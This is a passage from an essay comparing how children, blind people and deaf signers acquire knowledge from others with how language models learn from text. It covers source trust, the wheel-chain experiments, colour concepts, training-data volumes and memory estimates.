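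A child who copies the useless step has inherited a false belief if they think it opens the box, or a custom if they think it is the proper way to do things. Either way, the child adopts the idea without testing it, as the women of Yasawa do with their food taboos. A frame can contain both false beliefs and customs.

### Judging the source

Copying everyone would also spread their mistakes. In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, Koenig and Harris (2005) ran three experiments with 119 preschoolers to test whether children take a speaker's record into account. In one experiment, two speakers named familiar objects, one correctly and the other wrongly, and then gave conflicting names for objects the children did not know. Four-year-olds expected the accurate speaker to be right again, and preferred to ask that speaker and accept the answer. Three-year-olds did not, but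 both age groups trusted a knowledgeable speaker over an ignorant one.

The younger children may have struggled because they did not fully understand that people can hold false beliefs, an explanation Pasquini and colleagues (2007) attribute to Koenig and Harris. The task may also have been hard to follow. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) reports that Pasquini's group kept the speakers in the same places, repeated what each had said, and used four familiar objects instead of three. Under these conditions, three-year-olds also kept track of who had been accurate.

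Accuracy can matter more to children than age. Corriveau describes an experiment by Jaswal and Neely in which 3- and 4-year-olds at first trusted an adult more than another child, but came to trust the child more if the adult then made mistakes and the child did not.

Children can tell that a speaker is wrong to call a ball a shoe only because other people have taught them both words. In this game, then, they check a new informant against earlier ones, which a learner with only text can also do in principle. Outside the game, children can sometimes check a claim by looking.

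People often can't easily see who is right, because the effects of a diet or a hunting technique take too long to appear. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that people then copy those whom others respect and listen to. In their view, learners defer to a skilled person in exchange for access to that person. Since a learner rarely knows which habits made the person successful, it makes sense to copy many of them. A good hunter's opinions on other subjects may therefore spread along with the hunting methods. This would help to explain why people inherit whole frames, including parts that contributed nothing to the success, rather than separate skills.

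### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two colleagues tested whether a chain of learners could improve a device that none of them understood. Students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. They could place a weight at any of 12 positions on each of four spokes, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 different wheels. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, but moving weights outwards can give it a better start by placing its centre of mass high and on the downhill side. The fastest wheels balance these two effects.

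The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Between the first and fifth generations, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres an hour, close to the maximum of about 154. The students then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The average score was 4.60 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth, so the wheels had improved with no sign that the students understood them better.

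In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of what made the wheel fast and passed it to the next student. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before, but the theories seem to have influenced what people tried. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 15 got one about keeping the weights near the axle, 17 got one about the centre of mass, 6 got one that covered both, and 18 got one that was no help.

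Students who inherited the axle theory mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They understood the principle behind it better than students without a theory, but understood the centre of mass less well. Students who inherited the centre-of-mass theory showed the opposite pattern. Both theories were correct but incomplete. A student who builds only balanced wheels never sees what an unbalanced one does, and students without a theory who built only balanced wheels had the same gap in their understanding. The gap therefore probably came from the wheels students tried, rather than directly from the theory they read.

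A frame could create a blind spot in the same way, by drawing a person's attention to one factor so that they collect evidence only about that factor. In the Lille experiment this did not slow the wheels, because only two factors mattered and each theory improved students' understanding of one but reduced their understanding of the other. Derex and colleagues expect such a narrow focus to do more harm in problems with many factors, where knowing more about one is unlikely to make up for neglecting the rest.

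The experiment does not isolate the effect of the written theory, because students also inherited their predecessor's wheels, which probably reflected the same ideas. A student who received the axle theory together with two balanced wheels may have been copying the wheels rather than using the theory.

Other researchers dispute the broader claim that understanding did not improve. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by a member of a research group in Lyon, criticises the test for offering "no difference" as a possible answer to every question, although this was never correct. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have lost roughly a third of the marks. The Lyon group repeated the experiment without this option and found that understanding rose along with speed.

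Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran another version with 90 people in Gothenburg. Scores on the test rose slightly but were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheels. The written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that the original test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. But people in every chain passed on their theories, so the experiment cannot show how much reading them helped.

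In Lille, Lyon and Gothenburg, speed tended to drop on a participant's first attempt. Högberg and colleagues think people initially set aside what they had inherited and explored for themselves. *Scientific American*'s "Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It" quotes a similar objection from the researcher Morin, who notes that the Lille students did not tinker at random. Derex and colleagues accept that reasoning plays some part, though Boyd still thinks the evidence favours the cultural explanation.

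Together, the three experiments support a more modest conclusion than the original one. People can improve an inherited design without fully understanding it, but they probably learn something about how it works along the way. The evidence that students with different theories built different wheels does not depend on the disputed test.

Incomplete understanding is a bigger problem when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without knowing why it works may be unable to adapt it when the usual materials run out. By the same reasoning, a student who copied a fast wheel might not know how to adjust it for a different track.

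### How training weights its sources

A four-year-old can disregard a speaker who has often been wrong. Plain pretraining has no separate step that does this. It reduces the average penalty over all N tokens in the corpus:

average penalty = (1/N) × Σ −log₂ p(next token | preceding text)

Every token in a corpus of N tokens has the same weight, 1/N, whoever wrote it. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 careless forum posts about a disease, each 100 tokens long, and one careful textbook chapter of 10,000 tokens. The posts total 10 million tokens and outweigh the chapter by 1,000 to 1.

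Developers can change this ratio by selecting the data. If they filter out 90 percent of the posts and train on the chapter ten times, the posts outweigh it by only 10 to 1. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on more than three passes through Wikipedia but used less than half of its filtered web pages. The developers, or a filtering program they wrote, therefore make many of the choices that people make for themselves when they decide whom to listen to.

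Even if training gives all text equal weight, a model need not treat every claim as equally credible. Since it predicts each token from the text before it, it can learn that a claim is common in forum posts and rare in textbooks. The style of a passage, or a web address at the top, can indicate which kind of text to expect. But training to predict text rewards accuracy on both kinds. The model's answer to a plain question therefore depends on which kind the question resembles, and on later training.

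The penalty also encourages something like overimitation. If nearly all written instructions for a task include a useless step, a model predicts them better by including it. When the adult in Lyons and colleagues' experiment turned a cage by an awkward handle, 78 percent of the children who copied this useless action found an easier way to turn the cage. Pretraining, by contrast, doesn't reward a model for a better method unless the writer used it too.

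### Learning which source to rely on

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, ran a test similar in structure to the children's naming game. They further trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on short statements that gave famous people meaningless aliases. One statement might say that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters, which served as the names of two sources.

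In the first stage, separate questions and answers showed which source was right. If the reliable source had said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" fitted Cleopatra, but if the unreliable source had said that "abc" was Socrates, the answers about "abc" fitted somebody else. In the second stage, the model saw only true statements from both sources about new aliases, without questions and answers.

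The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had come from the reliable source. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions with different strings and people. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the sources differently, so the first stage must have changed how much it learned from later text. The researchers therefore call the effect implicit meta-learning, or learning how to learn without explicit training.

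The researchers also varied how reliable the two sources were. When both were right half the time, the source made no difference. When one was right 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, the model absorbed the better source's false statements more than the worse source's true ones. The source's overall reliability outweighed the evidence about the particular case, much as people may adopt a respected person's mistakes.

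One result complicates the comparison with trust. In the second stage, the researchers added statements from a third source that the model had never seen. When they asked it directly who an alias stood for, it did better with this unknown source than with the reliable one. They could not explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two stages. There is therefore clearer evidence that the model learned to prefer reliable sources to unreliable ones than that it learned to prefer them to unknown ones.

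A person might remember a claim, recall who made it, and then decide whether to believe it, but the model probably did something else. The researchers could not tell from its internal activity while it answered a question which source had defined the alias. They did find that training on statements from the reliable source changed the parameters in a way that was better aligned with the change that would improve answers about the same person. Learning such a statement would therefore help more with the questions. This fits the result, but the researchers do not know what produces the alignment.

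The children also needed far less evidence than the model. They heard each speaker name three or four objects, while the model saw about a thousand statements from each source, along with questions and answers about them. The researchers describe their data as toy datasets and have not reproduced the effect with the kind of text developers normally train models on. They did find it in other language models, more strongly in larger ones, and in an image-recognition network.

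Even if the effect also occurs in ordinary pretraining, it would favour sources that agree with the rest of the corpus, whether or not they are accurate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread misunderstandings or conspiracy theories could make each other look reliable. Children who judge a new speaker by what others have taught them run a similar risk.

Developers can also label sources openly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, who put a fixed string in front of useful documents and found that the model answered questions about those documents better. In 2025, Tianyu Gao and colleagues used source labels in ordinary pretraining. They put web addresses before the text for most of the training and left them out at the end so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched a conventionally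 trained one while using a third less data. This suggests that source labels help a model learn from text, but it doesn't show that the model can distinguish reliable addresses from unreliable ones.

### Choosing an unusual tool

Farrell and colleagues expect models to be weak at finding new solutions. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik had already tested this in 2023. In one of their problems, the task is to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round base, or a stove. The ruler is the object usually associated with a compass, but only the teapot helps, because one can trace around its base. The researchers also asked which object went best with the compass, to check whether people and models knew the usual association.

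Children aged 3 to 7 chose the useful object about 85 percent of the time, and adults about 95 percent. The best model, GPT-4, chose it about 76 percent of the time, and the others did considerably worse. The models came closer to people when asked only which objects belong together. In 2023 this was reasonable evidence that models relied more on familiar associations than people did and were less able to identify a new use for an object.

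Those scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026, when AI systems have solved open mathematical problems. A fair retest would need new objects, because the original problems have been public for years and may be in the training text. It would also have to distinguish a model that has read about tracing a circle around a pot from one that combines what it has read about the shape of teapots and about drawing. The second model would have inherited both pieces of knowledge but found the solution itself, as Lupyan and colleagues would expect.

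## Concepts learned from words alone: blind people and text-only models

People born blind can learn the colours of things only from other people, because colour can't be felt or heard. This makes them the closest human case to a language model trained only on text. The match is imperfect because blind people can also touch and hear things, and ask questions.

Kelli, a blind four-year-old in Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's 1985 study, knew that physical things have colours and thoughts do not, and that only eyes can perceive colour. Her knowledge counts against the view of the philosopher John Locke, who expected blind people to learn little about colour from words alone. He thought a blind person who had heard that marigolds are yellow could repeat the sentence and still believe that "yellow" described how marigolds feel.

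### Animals that blind people have never seen

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education to sort 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The participants worked from cards with the animals' names in Braille or print. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two in the same pile, then correlated the blind group's counts with the sighted group's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two groups had the same pattern, and 0 that their patterns were unrelated.

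They also measured how easily sighted people could describe their piles. The last column of the table is roughly the chance that two words picked at random from those descriptions are the same.

| Sorting by | Blind group with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
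| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Blind people did not seem to rely mainly on remembering what others had told them about appearance, because they did worst on colour, which is the easiest to put into words. Sighted people put the polar bear, the sheep and the swan in a white pile, but the blind group's colour piles showed no such pattern. The groups agreed most on shape, which is the hardest to describe.

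Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Their mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur and 30 percent said the same of elephants, which would be sensible guesses about land mammals. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Fifty-five percent of the blind group correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, compared with 20 percent of the sighted group.

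Blind people's knowledge was also coarser. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears as larger than cows. *Gestural and verbal evidence of conceptual representation differences*, a 2025 study of gestures and feature lists, likewise found that blind and sighted people share much conceptual knowledge but differ in the details, particularly for animals.

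One weakness in the argument against remembered descriptions is that a colour may be easy to describe but seldom mentioned. Speakers have little reason to tell anybody that a polar bear is white. Kim and colleagues considered this but knew of no evidence for it. Language models have since provided some evidence, as smaller ones sometimes give "green" as the colour of a banana, apparently because writers mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual. Parents of blind children do not seem to make up for this by describing more, since *Comparing language input in homes of blind and sighted children* found that both blind and sighted children hear equal amounts of speech about visual things.

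Blind people also learn shapes by touch, so not all of their agreement with sighted people about shape can count as learning from words. A blind person may have handled a toy giraffe, and Locke thought that blind people could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description because they know other shapes by touch. But the knowledge that an ostrich is a bird and that birds have feathers usually comes from other people. The blind participants probably inherited the categories and worked out many of the details themselves.

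### Facts about colour and reasons for colour

Judy Kim and her colleagues later distinguished knowing an object's colour from understanding why it has one. They asked 20 blind and 19 sighted adults for the common colours of 54 objects (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). Only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted participants. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour, and thought it less likely that two books would.

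The researchers then described objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem used for power and a yellow device for spraying chemicals in the home. Participants guessed whether another object of the same kind would have the same colour, and the two groups again gave similar answers. Because the objects were invented, nobody could have remembered a description of them, so both groups must have applied a general idea of how colour depends on nature, purpose and taste.

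That general idea is a small frame, and blind people had acquired it without many of the facts that sighted people would use to illustrate it. Conversely, in an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, blind people gave colour less weight than sighted people did when judging how similar objects were, even if they knew that bananas are yellow.

Researchers from the same laboratory at Johns Hopkins University later tested the general idea on objects that people make. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. Having many colours helps the first object in each pair do its job, by appealing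 to children or distinguishing flavours, but does not help the second.

Blind and sighted people gave more colours to the same objects, and the effect was statistically the same size in both groups. Their estimates also correlated strongly with other people's ratings of how useful many colours would be (0.82 for blind people and 0.84 for sighted people). When asked for reasons, a blind participant said that colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant mentioned fairy-tale books at home.

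GPT-4, tested on the same questions, made the same distinction between colourful and plain objects. Its estimates correlated at 0.5 on average with those of individual blind people, and equally with those of sighted people. Blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, and other sighted people's at 0.72. The model was therefore fairly close to people, but further from both groups than they were from each other.

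GPT-4's answers about the difference within each pair, such as how many more colours the storybook has than the manual, correlated with the blind group's at 0.60 but with the sighted group's at only 0.23. This might mean that learning from words affects people and models in similar ways. With 30 pairs, though, much of the gap between the two correlations could be due to chance, and blind and sighted people's answers still correlated at 0.51.

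The model's explanations are harder to interpret. When asked about the manual, it wrote that "most I've seen" have a base colour, an accent colour and black text. It had seen no manuals in the ordinary sense, so it had presumably learned both the answer and this way of justifying it from sighted writers. Such an explanation is poor evidence of how the model reached its estimate. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it uses anything like a theory of why objects are colourful or relies on a much larger memory for text.

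Blind people and text-only models seem to differ in how much they remember of the descriptions they have encountered. GPT-4 can say that an aardvark is brown and an axolotl pink, while many blind adults cannot say that a polar bear is white. A person who has forgotten most of the descriptions they heard needs a general idea to fill the gaps, but a model that has retained far more of them can often answer without one. A correct answer about colour is therefore weaker evidence about a model's frames than about a blind person's.

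### How much of the senses is in text

If people's descriptions contain information about the senses, a model should be able to recover some of it without seeing or hearing anything. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, sounds, tastes and other sensations are. The models' answers correlated significantly with people's judgments in all six datasets.

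The models' answers also reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral found in human judgments. Colour judgments form a wheel because people judge violet to be close to both red and blue, although violet and red light lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. Pitch judgments form a spiral because notes an octave apart sound alike despite their different frequencies. A table of wavelengths alone would not produce the colour wheel, so the models probably learned it from how people write about colour.

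This gives a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, as Marjieh and colleagues point out, since a better model might extract more. In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, LNU, Pernell and colleagues (2024) asked blind people, sighted people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether somebody could see or hear a thing from next to it, across the street or a block away. Blind and sighted people agreed closely, and both models' answers correlated highly with theirs, although the models underestimated how much people can perceive.

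GPT-4 may not have learned from text alone. Hauptman and colleagues, like LNU and colleagues, describe the GPT-4 they tested as trained only on text, but Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained on images too. If so, its answers about colour may draw partly on images, even when a user can send it only text. The results for GPT-3.5 are safer evidence of what can be learned from text.

Similarity judgments also test only relations between sensations. A learner could know that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing what any of them looks like. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps by comparing models' ratings of about 4,442 words with two large collections of human ratings. One collection covers mostly non-sensory features, such as how pleasant or familiar a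 word is. In the other, people rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through each sense and through actions of body parts such as the hand or foot.

Models resembled people most on non-sensory features, less on sensory ones, and very little on bodily action. For example, text shows that kicking is aggressive and involves a foot, but writers rarely describe how much the rest of the body takes part, because readers have bodies of their own. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on visual features, which suggests that missing experience explains at least part of the gap. An earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), adds that partial access to the senses might be enough for a learner to form human-like concepts.

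The low scores may also reflect trouble with the rating task. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which models rated words better after further training on some of the human ratings, still without sensors or a body. Either the models already had some of the knowledge and learned to express it on the scale, or the ratings supplied what ordinary text leaves out. In the second case, the models still learned about the body from human testimony, but of a kind people rarely write down.

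It is also unclear how much pictures help. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) compared models that handle images and text with matching text-only models on a test of sensory contrasts between words. Accuracy ranged from 50 to 70 percent, and the models with vision did no better than the others and sometimes worse. Xu and colleagues' result suggests that pictures do help, but the two studies measured different things. A model may learn from pictures what a lemon looks like without connecting this to how it uses the word "sour" or "bright".

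Both studies prompted models with specific questions about the senses. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) instead repeated two experiments in which people list whatever properties come to mind for an abstract concept. People's lists for abstract words draw heavily on feelings, bodily states and social situations. The paper found a large and consistent gap between people and the 21 models it tested, including some of the leading models of 2026. Other studies it cites found that models can approximate people's ratings of how words relate to feelings and the senses, and its own tests found internal features related to such experience in Google's Gemma models.

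For frames, the open-ended lists matter more than the ratings. A model may have inherited the knowledge that shame involves a hot face and lowered eyes, yet list "a moral emotion" first. The difference may come from post-training, which rewards tidy, informative answers, rather than from pretraining. A person who wanted to please an examiner might write a similar list.

### People who lack some of the words

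Unlike blind people, who have language but lack sight, some deaf people can see the world but grew up without access to the language around them. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who could not hear Spanish, had never learned a conventional sign language, and communicated with gestures they had developed at home. These adults held jobs, used money and lived among people who count.

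When they described a set of more than three things, the number of fingers they held up was often slightly off. They also made mistakes when they only had to lay out as many objects as they were shown, so the trouble was not just in communicating the number. Hearing adults with no schooling did not have this difficulty, which makes a lack of education an unlikely explanation. Watching other people count apparently did not make up for never having learned a counting list.

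Studies of how people understand others' beliefs find a similar result. In the usual test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, somebody else moves it, and the participant has to say or show where the character will look for it. Deaf children with signing parents generally pass at about the same age as hearing children, but deaf children who gain access to sign language late tend to pass later. Deaf adults without a conventional language can also struggle with the test, despite decades of watching people act on mistaken beliefs.

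Adults with aphasia can usually still understand other minds, so Lupyan and colleagues suggest that people may need language to develop this ability but not to keep using it. Their explanation is that people mostly find out what others think by being told.

The history of Nicaraguan Sign Language supports them. The language began after new schools started bringing deaf pupils together in the late 1970s, and younger pupils made it richer. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that the first generation, by then adults, understood false beliefs less well than the younger signers. Two years later, the older signers had learned more words for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs had improved. Like the Polar Inuit with their kayaks, they gained an ability after meeting people who already had it.

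These studies are small, and they cannot show that the words alone made the difference, because people who grow up without a language also miss many conversations, stories and explanations. Still, the blind participants mostly lacked detail about appearance, while the people without language were unsure of exact numbers and other people's false beliefs. We would expect this difference if, as Lupyan argues, words carry abstractions.

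### Whether language and vision models converge

A model could also acquire human-like concepts because the structure of the world leads learners to them. Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed in 2024 that as neural networks improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, whether they learn from text or from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, which Levine also uses. Levine takes the shadows to be traces of human minds, but Huh and colleagues think that text and images are both shadows of one reality.

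A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and the numbers in a language model have no direct counterparts in a vision model. Huh and colleagues therefore compared neighbours. They gave pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then found the k pictures that the first model represents as most similar to a given picture, and the k captions that the second represents as most similar to its caption. The score is the average overlap across all n pairs:

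alignment = (1/n) × Σ (neighbours in common for pair i) / k

Suppose k is 10 and the picture shows a lighthouse. If three of the ten pictures nearest to it have captions among the ten nearest to its own caption, the lighthouse scores 0.3. With about a thousand pairs, chance would give roughly 10/1,000 = 0.01. Better language models were more closely aligned with vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16, so even the best-aligned pair of models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

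Both kinds of model may instead align because they inherit their categories from people. Many vision models learn from captions or labels that people wrote, which would pass on human categories directly. Captions and labels cannot be the whole explanation, because Huh and colleagues also found some alignment in models trained on images without them. But people still choose what to photograph, and usually put something they have a name for in the middle of the frame. The captions in the test describe whatever the photographer or writer thought worth mentioning. Two models could therefore converge because both are learning what interests people.

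Lupyan and colleagues cite a finding that fits this second explanation. Adding language to networks trained on images made their representations much more similar to those of people looking at pictures. If images alone led every good learner to the same representation, adding language should have made less difference. However, a stronger image model might have matched people equally well without language.

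One experiment shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations in people. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, asked 63 people to judge the similarity of 100 natural scenes and, separately, of 100 sentences describing them. The judgments converged on a shared set of dimensions. Huh and colleagues would expect this of two views of one world, but the participants had both sight and language and may have described the scenes to themselves. The sentences also contained only what a person had already picked out of the scenes.

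Blind people are a better test because they cannot learn by sight. They agree with sighted people about animal shapes but disagree about colours, which suggests that agreement depends on whether a feature is connected to other things the learner knows. Birds have wings for reasons that also affect how they move and where they live, so a learner can infer wings from several other facts. White fur and white feathers have no such common cause, so without sight or an explicit description, a learner has little reason to group the polar bear with the swan.

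Xu and colleagues' findings on bodily action raise the same difficulty for models, though Huh and colleagues could reply that their hypothesis concerns how the gap changes as models improve, not its size at any one time. To rule out human selection, researchers would need to train an image model on footage that nobody framed or labelled, such as footage from cameras fixed to wild animals. If that model and a language model still represented the same things as similar, and the match grew closer as both models improved, inherited categories would be a much less convincing explanation for the match.

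## Measurements of how much text goes in and how much is retained

GPT-4 may know the colours of more things than many blind adults do because its training text contains far more words than any person hears or reads, and because it may be able to store more of them. Researchers have roughly estimated both differences. They have also searched models for stored passages and tried to find the training documents that led to particular answers.

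### Words heard and words read

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a child in a talkative home hears up to about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Where people speak little, the figure is closer to 100,000 a month. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a separate estimate that children encounter 2 to 7 million words a year, which falls within Frank's range.

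Many companies keep the size of their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data of the 2025 model OLMo 2 32B. If a token averages three quarters of an English word, that is about 3.45 trillion words. The last column of the table shows this number divided by Frank's estimates for people.

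| Person | Words heard or read | OLMo 2's words for each of theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 5-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 575,000 |
| 5-year-old who hears a lot of speech | 60 million | 57,500 |
| 20-year-old who hears little speech and does not read | 30 million | 115,000 |
| 20-year-old who hears a lot of speech and reads a lot | 400 million | 8,600 |

A person who heard and read at Frank's highest rates would need more than 150,000 years to take in as much text as OLMo 2 was trained on. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes trillions of words as typical, so OLMo 2 is not exceptional. Frank's comparison used GPT-3, with 500 billion tokens, so the gap between models and people has grown about ninefold since then.

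The ratios exaggerate how inefficiently models learn, because a model also learns more. A child inherits the part of a culture that a family, a school and some friends pass on. A model's corpus includes law, organic chemistry and the plots of thousands of novels, which together are more than any one person knows. Still, a child who has heard only a few million words can learn the rules of a new board game, whereas Frank thought models trained on so little text could at best produce incoherent continuations.

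Frank offers three explanations, which may all be partly right. Evolution may have given infants some knowledge of objects and agents, or brains that acquire it quickly. Children also see, hear and touch what people are talking about. Much of the speech they hear comes from conversations they take part in, with adults who simplify what they say.

### Counting what the eyes take in

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who formerly led AI research at Meta, objects to comparing words alone, because a child also takes in a vast amount through the eyes. The size of the difference depends on assumptions about the eye. Suppose that each eye sends the brain a million bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

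16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes

At about 4 bytes a token, OLMo 2's training text comes to 18 trillion bytes. By this count, the child has received about six times as much data as the model.

But bytes measure volume, and most of what the eyes send is repetition. A bedroom wall looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Text carries far more information per byte, and it includes things that nobody could learn by looking. A girl on Yasawa could watch moray eels for years without discovering that they are dangerous to eat in pregnancy, but her aunt can tell her in one sentence.

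Counting bytes also ignores what the learner does. Technology Networks describes a framework by Caroline Rowland and colleagues, who attribute children's advantage to active learning that combines several senses. A child who drops a cup to see what happens receives about as many bytes as one who watches somebody else drop it, but has chosen what to observe.

Explanations of children's efficiency that depend mainly on sight don't easily account for blind children, who learn to talk from about as much speech as sighted children. Something else must make blind children far more efficient than a language model. Touch and hearing may be enough, or the advantage may come from conversation or from the way the brain learns.

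Researchers at New York University trained a model on footage from a camera worn by one baby. Scientific American suggested that the right kind of data could greatly narrow the gap between machines and people. But the experiment does not separate learning by sight from inheriting knowledge through language, because the model also learned from the words adults spoke to the baby.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

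The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version. The standard corpus includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and a simplified edition of Wikipedia. The 100-million-word limit is generous, because a child who heard 7 million words a year would need about 14 years to reach it, and the rules also let a model go through the text ten times.

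On the challenge's own evaluation, the first-round winners did better than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on vastly more text (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries trained on a small corpus came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at picking the grammatical sentence from two nearly identical ones. On a test of basic world knowledge, however, most scores stayed close to 50 percent, about what guessing would give.

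The organisers had also hoped to test the models by giving them instructions or examples in a prompt, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn a task this way. They cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. This supports Frank's contrast with the child who learns a board game. Another study from the same workshop, by Raha Askari and colleagues, tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

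Two versions of the challenge are relevant to Frank's explanations. In one, models could learn from pictures with captions, but the only entry scored below the organisers' own models. In the other, a larger model gave a smaller one feedback, for example by grading the stories it wrote. This worked, though not as well as ordinary pretraining on the same number of words. We can't infer much about children from either result, because captioned photographs and scores from a Llama model are poor substitutes for seeing a kitchen and hearing a parent reply.

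The contrast between grammar and world knowledge matters more for inheritance. Nearly every sentence illustrates English grammar, so even a small sample repeats each common rule thousands of times, but a fact about fish poisoning may appear once in a billion words. Much of the extra text developers use may therefore teach models rare knowledge, which a person would usually look up or never need. All of this evidence comes from English, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a 2026 round that adds Dutch and Chinese.

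### How much people store

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult's memory holds about a billion bits of learned information, or 125 megabytes. He reached similar totals by several methods. In one, he treated each picture a person remembers as a random code of b bits. A new picture seems familiar if its code matches one of the n codes already in memory. The probability of a match is about n/2ᵇ. For example, if somebody who has studied 1,000 pictures wrongly recognises 6 percent of new ones, b must be about 14, since 1,000/2¹⁴ ≈ 0.06.

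Landauer's estimate covers what people show they have learned, which may be much less than the brain could hold. Estimates based on the number of connections in the cortex give an upper limit of about 10 trillion bits. Landauer's methods also drew a detailed published critique, to which he replied.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated only how much an English speaker knows about the language itself. For each kind of knowledge, they estimated how much learning reduces the learner's uncertainty, measured in bits. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits in total, or nearly 2,000 bits a day for 18 years. Word meanings account for 12 million bits, the sounds of words for 400,000, and syntax for only about 700. If grammar really takes so little information, it is less surprising that the BabyLM models learn it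 from a small corpus.

The figure for meanings rests on a simple calculation. A typical adult knows about 40,000 words and idioms, and Mollica and Piantadosi assume that each meaning has a position along 300 dimensions, with about one bit needed for each:

40,000 × 300 × 1 bit = 12 million bits

They also calculated how much a child would have to learn if all 40,000 concepts were innate and the child only had to match each word to the right concept. There are 40,000! (40,000 × 39,999 × … × 1) possible matchings, so identifying the correct one takes log₂(40,000!) ≈ 554,000 bits. The inherited part of a vocabulary is more than 20 times as large if people learn the concepts as well as the labels. Lupyan would expect a figure nearer the larger estimate, at least for abstract concepts, while Tenenbaum's view of infants suggests that children already have some of the simpler ones.

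Both estimates are rough. Mollica and Piantadosi put the total between 0.8 million and 41 million bits, and the number of dimensions they use for word meaning comes from computer models rather than from measurements of people. They also leave out what a person knows about the world apart from the language, which is probably most of what a person inherits, including most frames.

### How much a model can store

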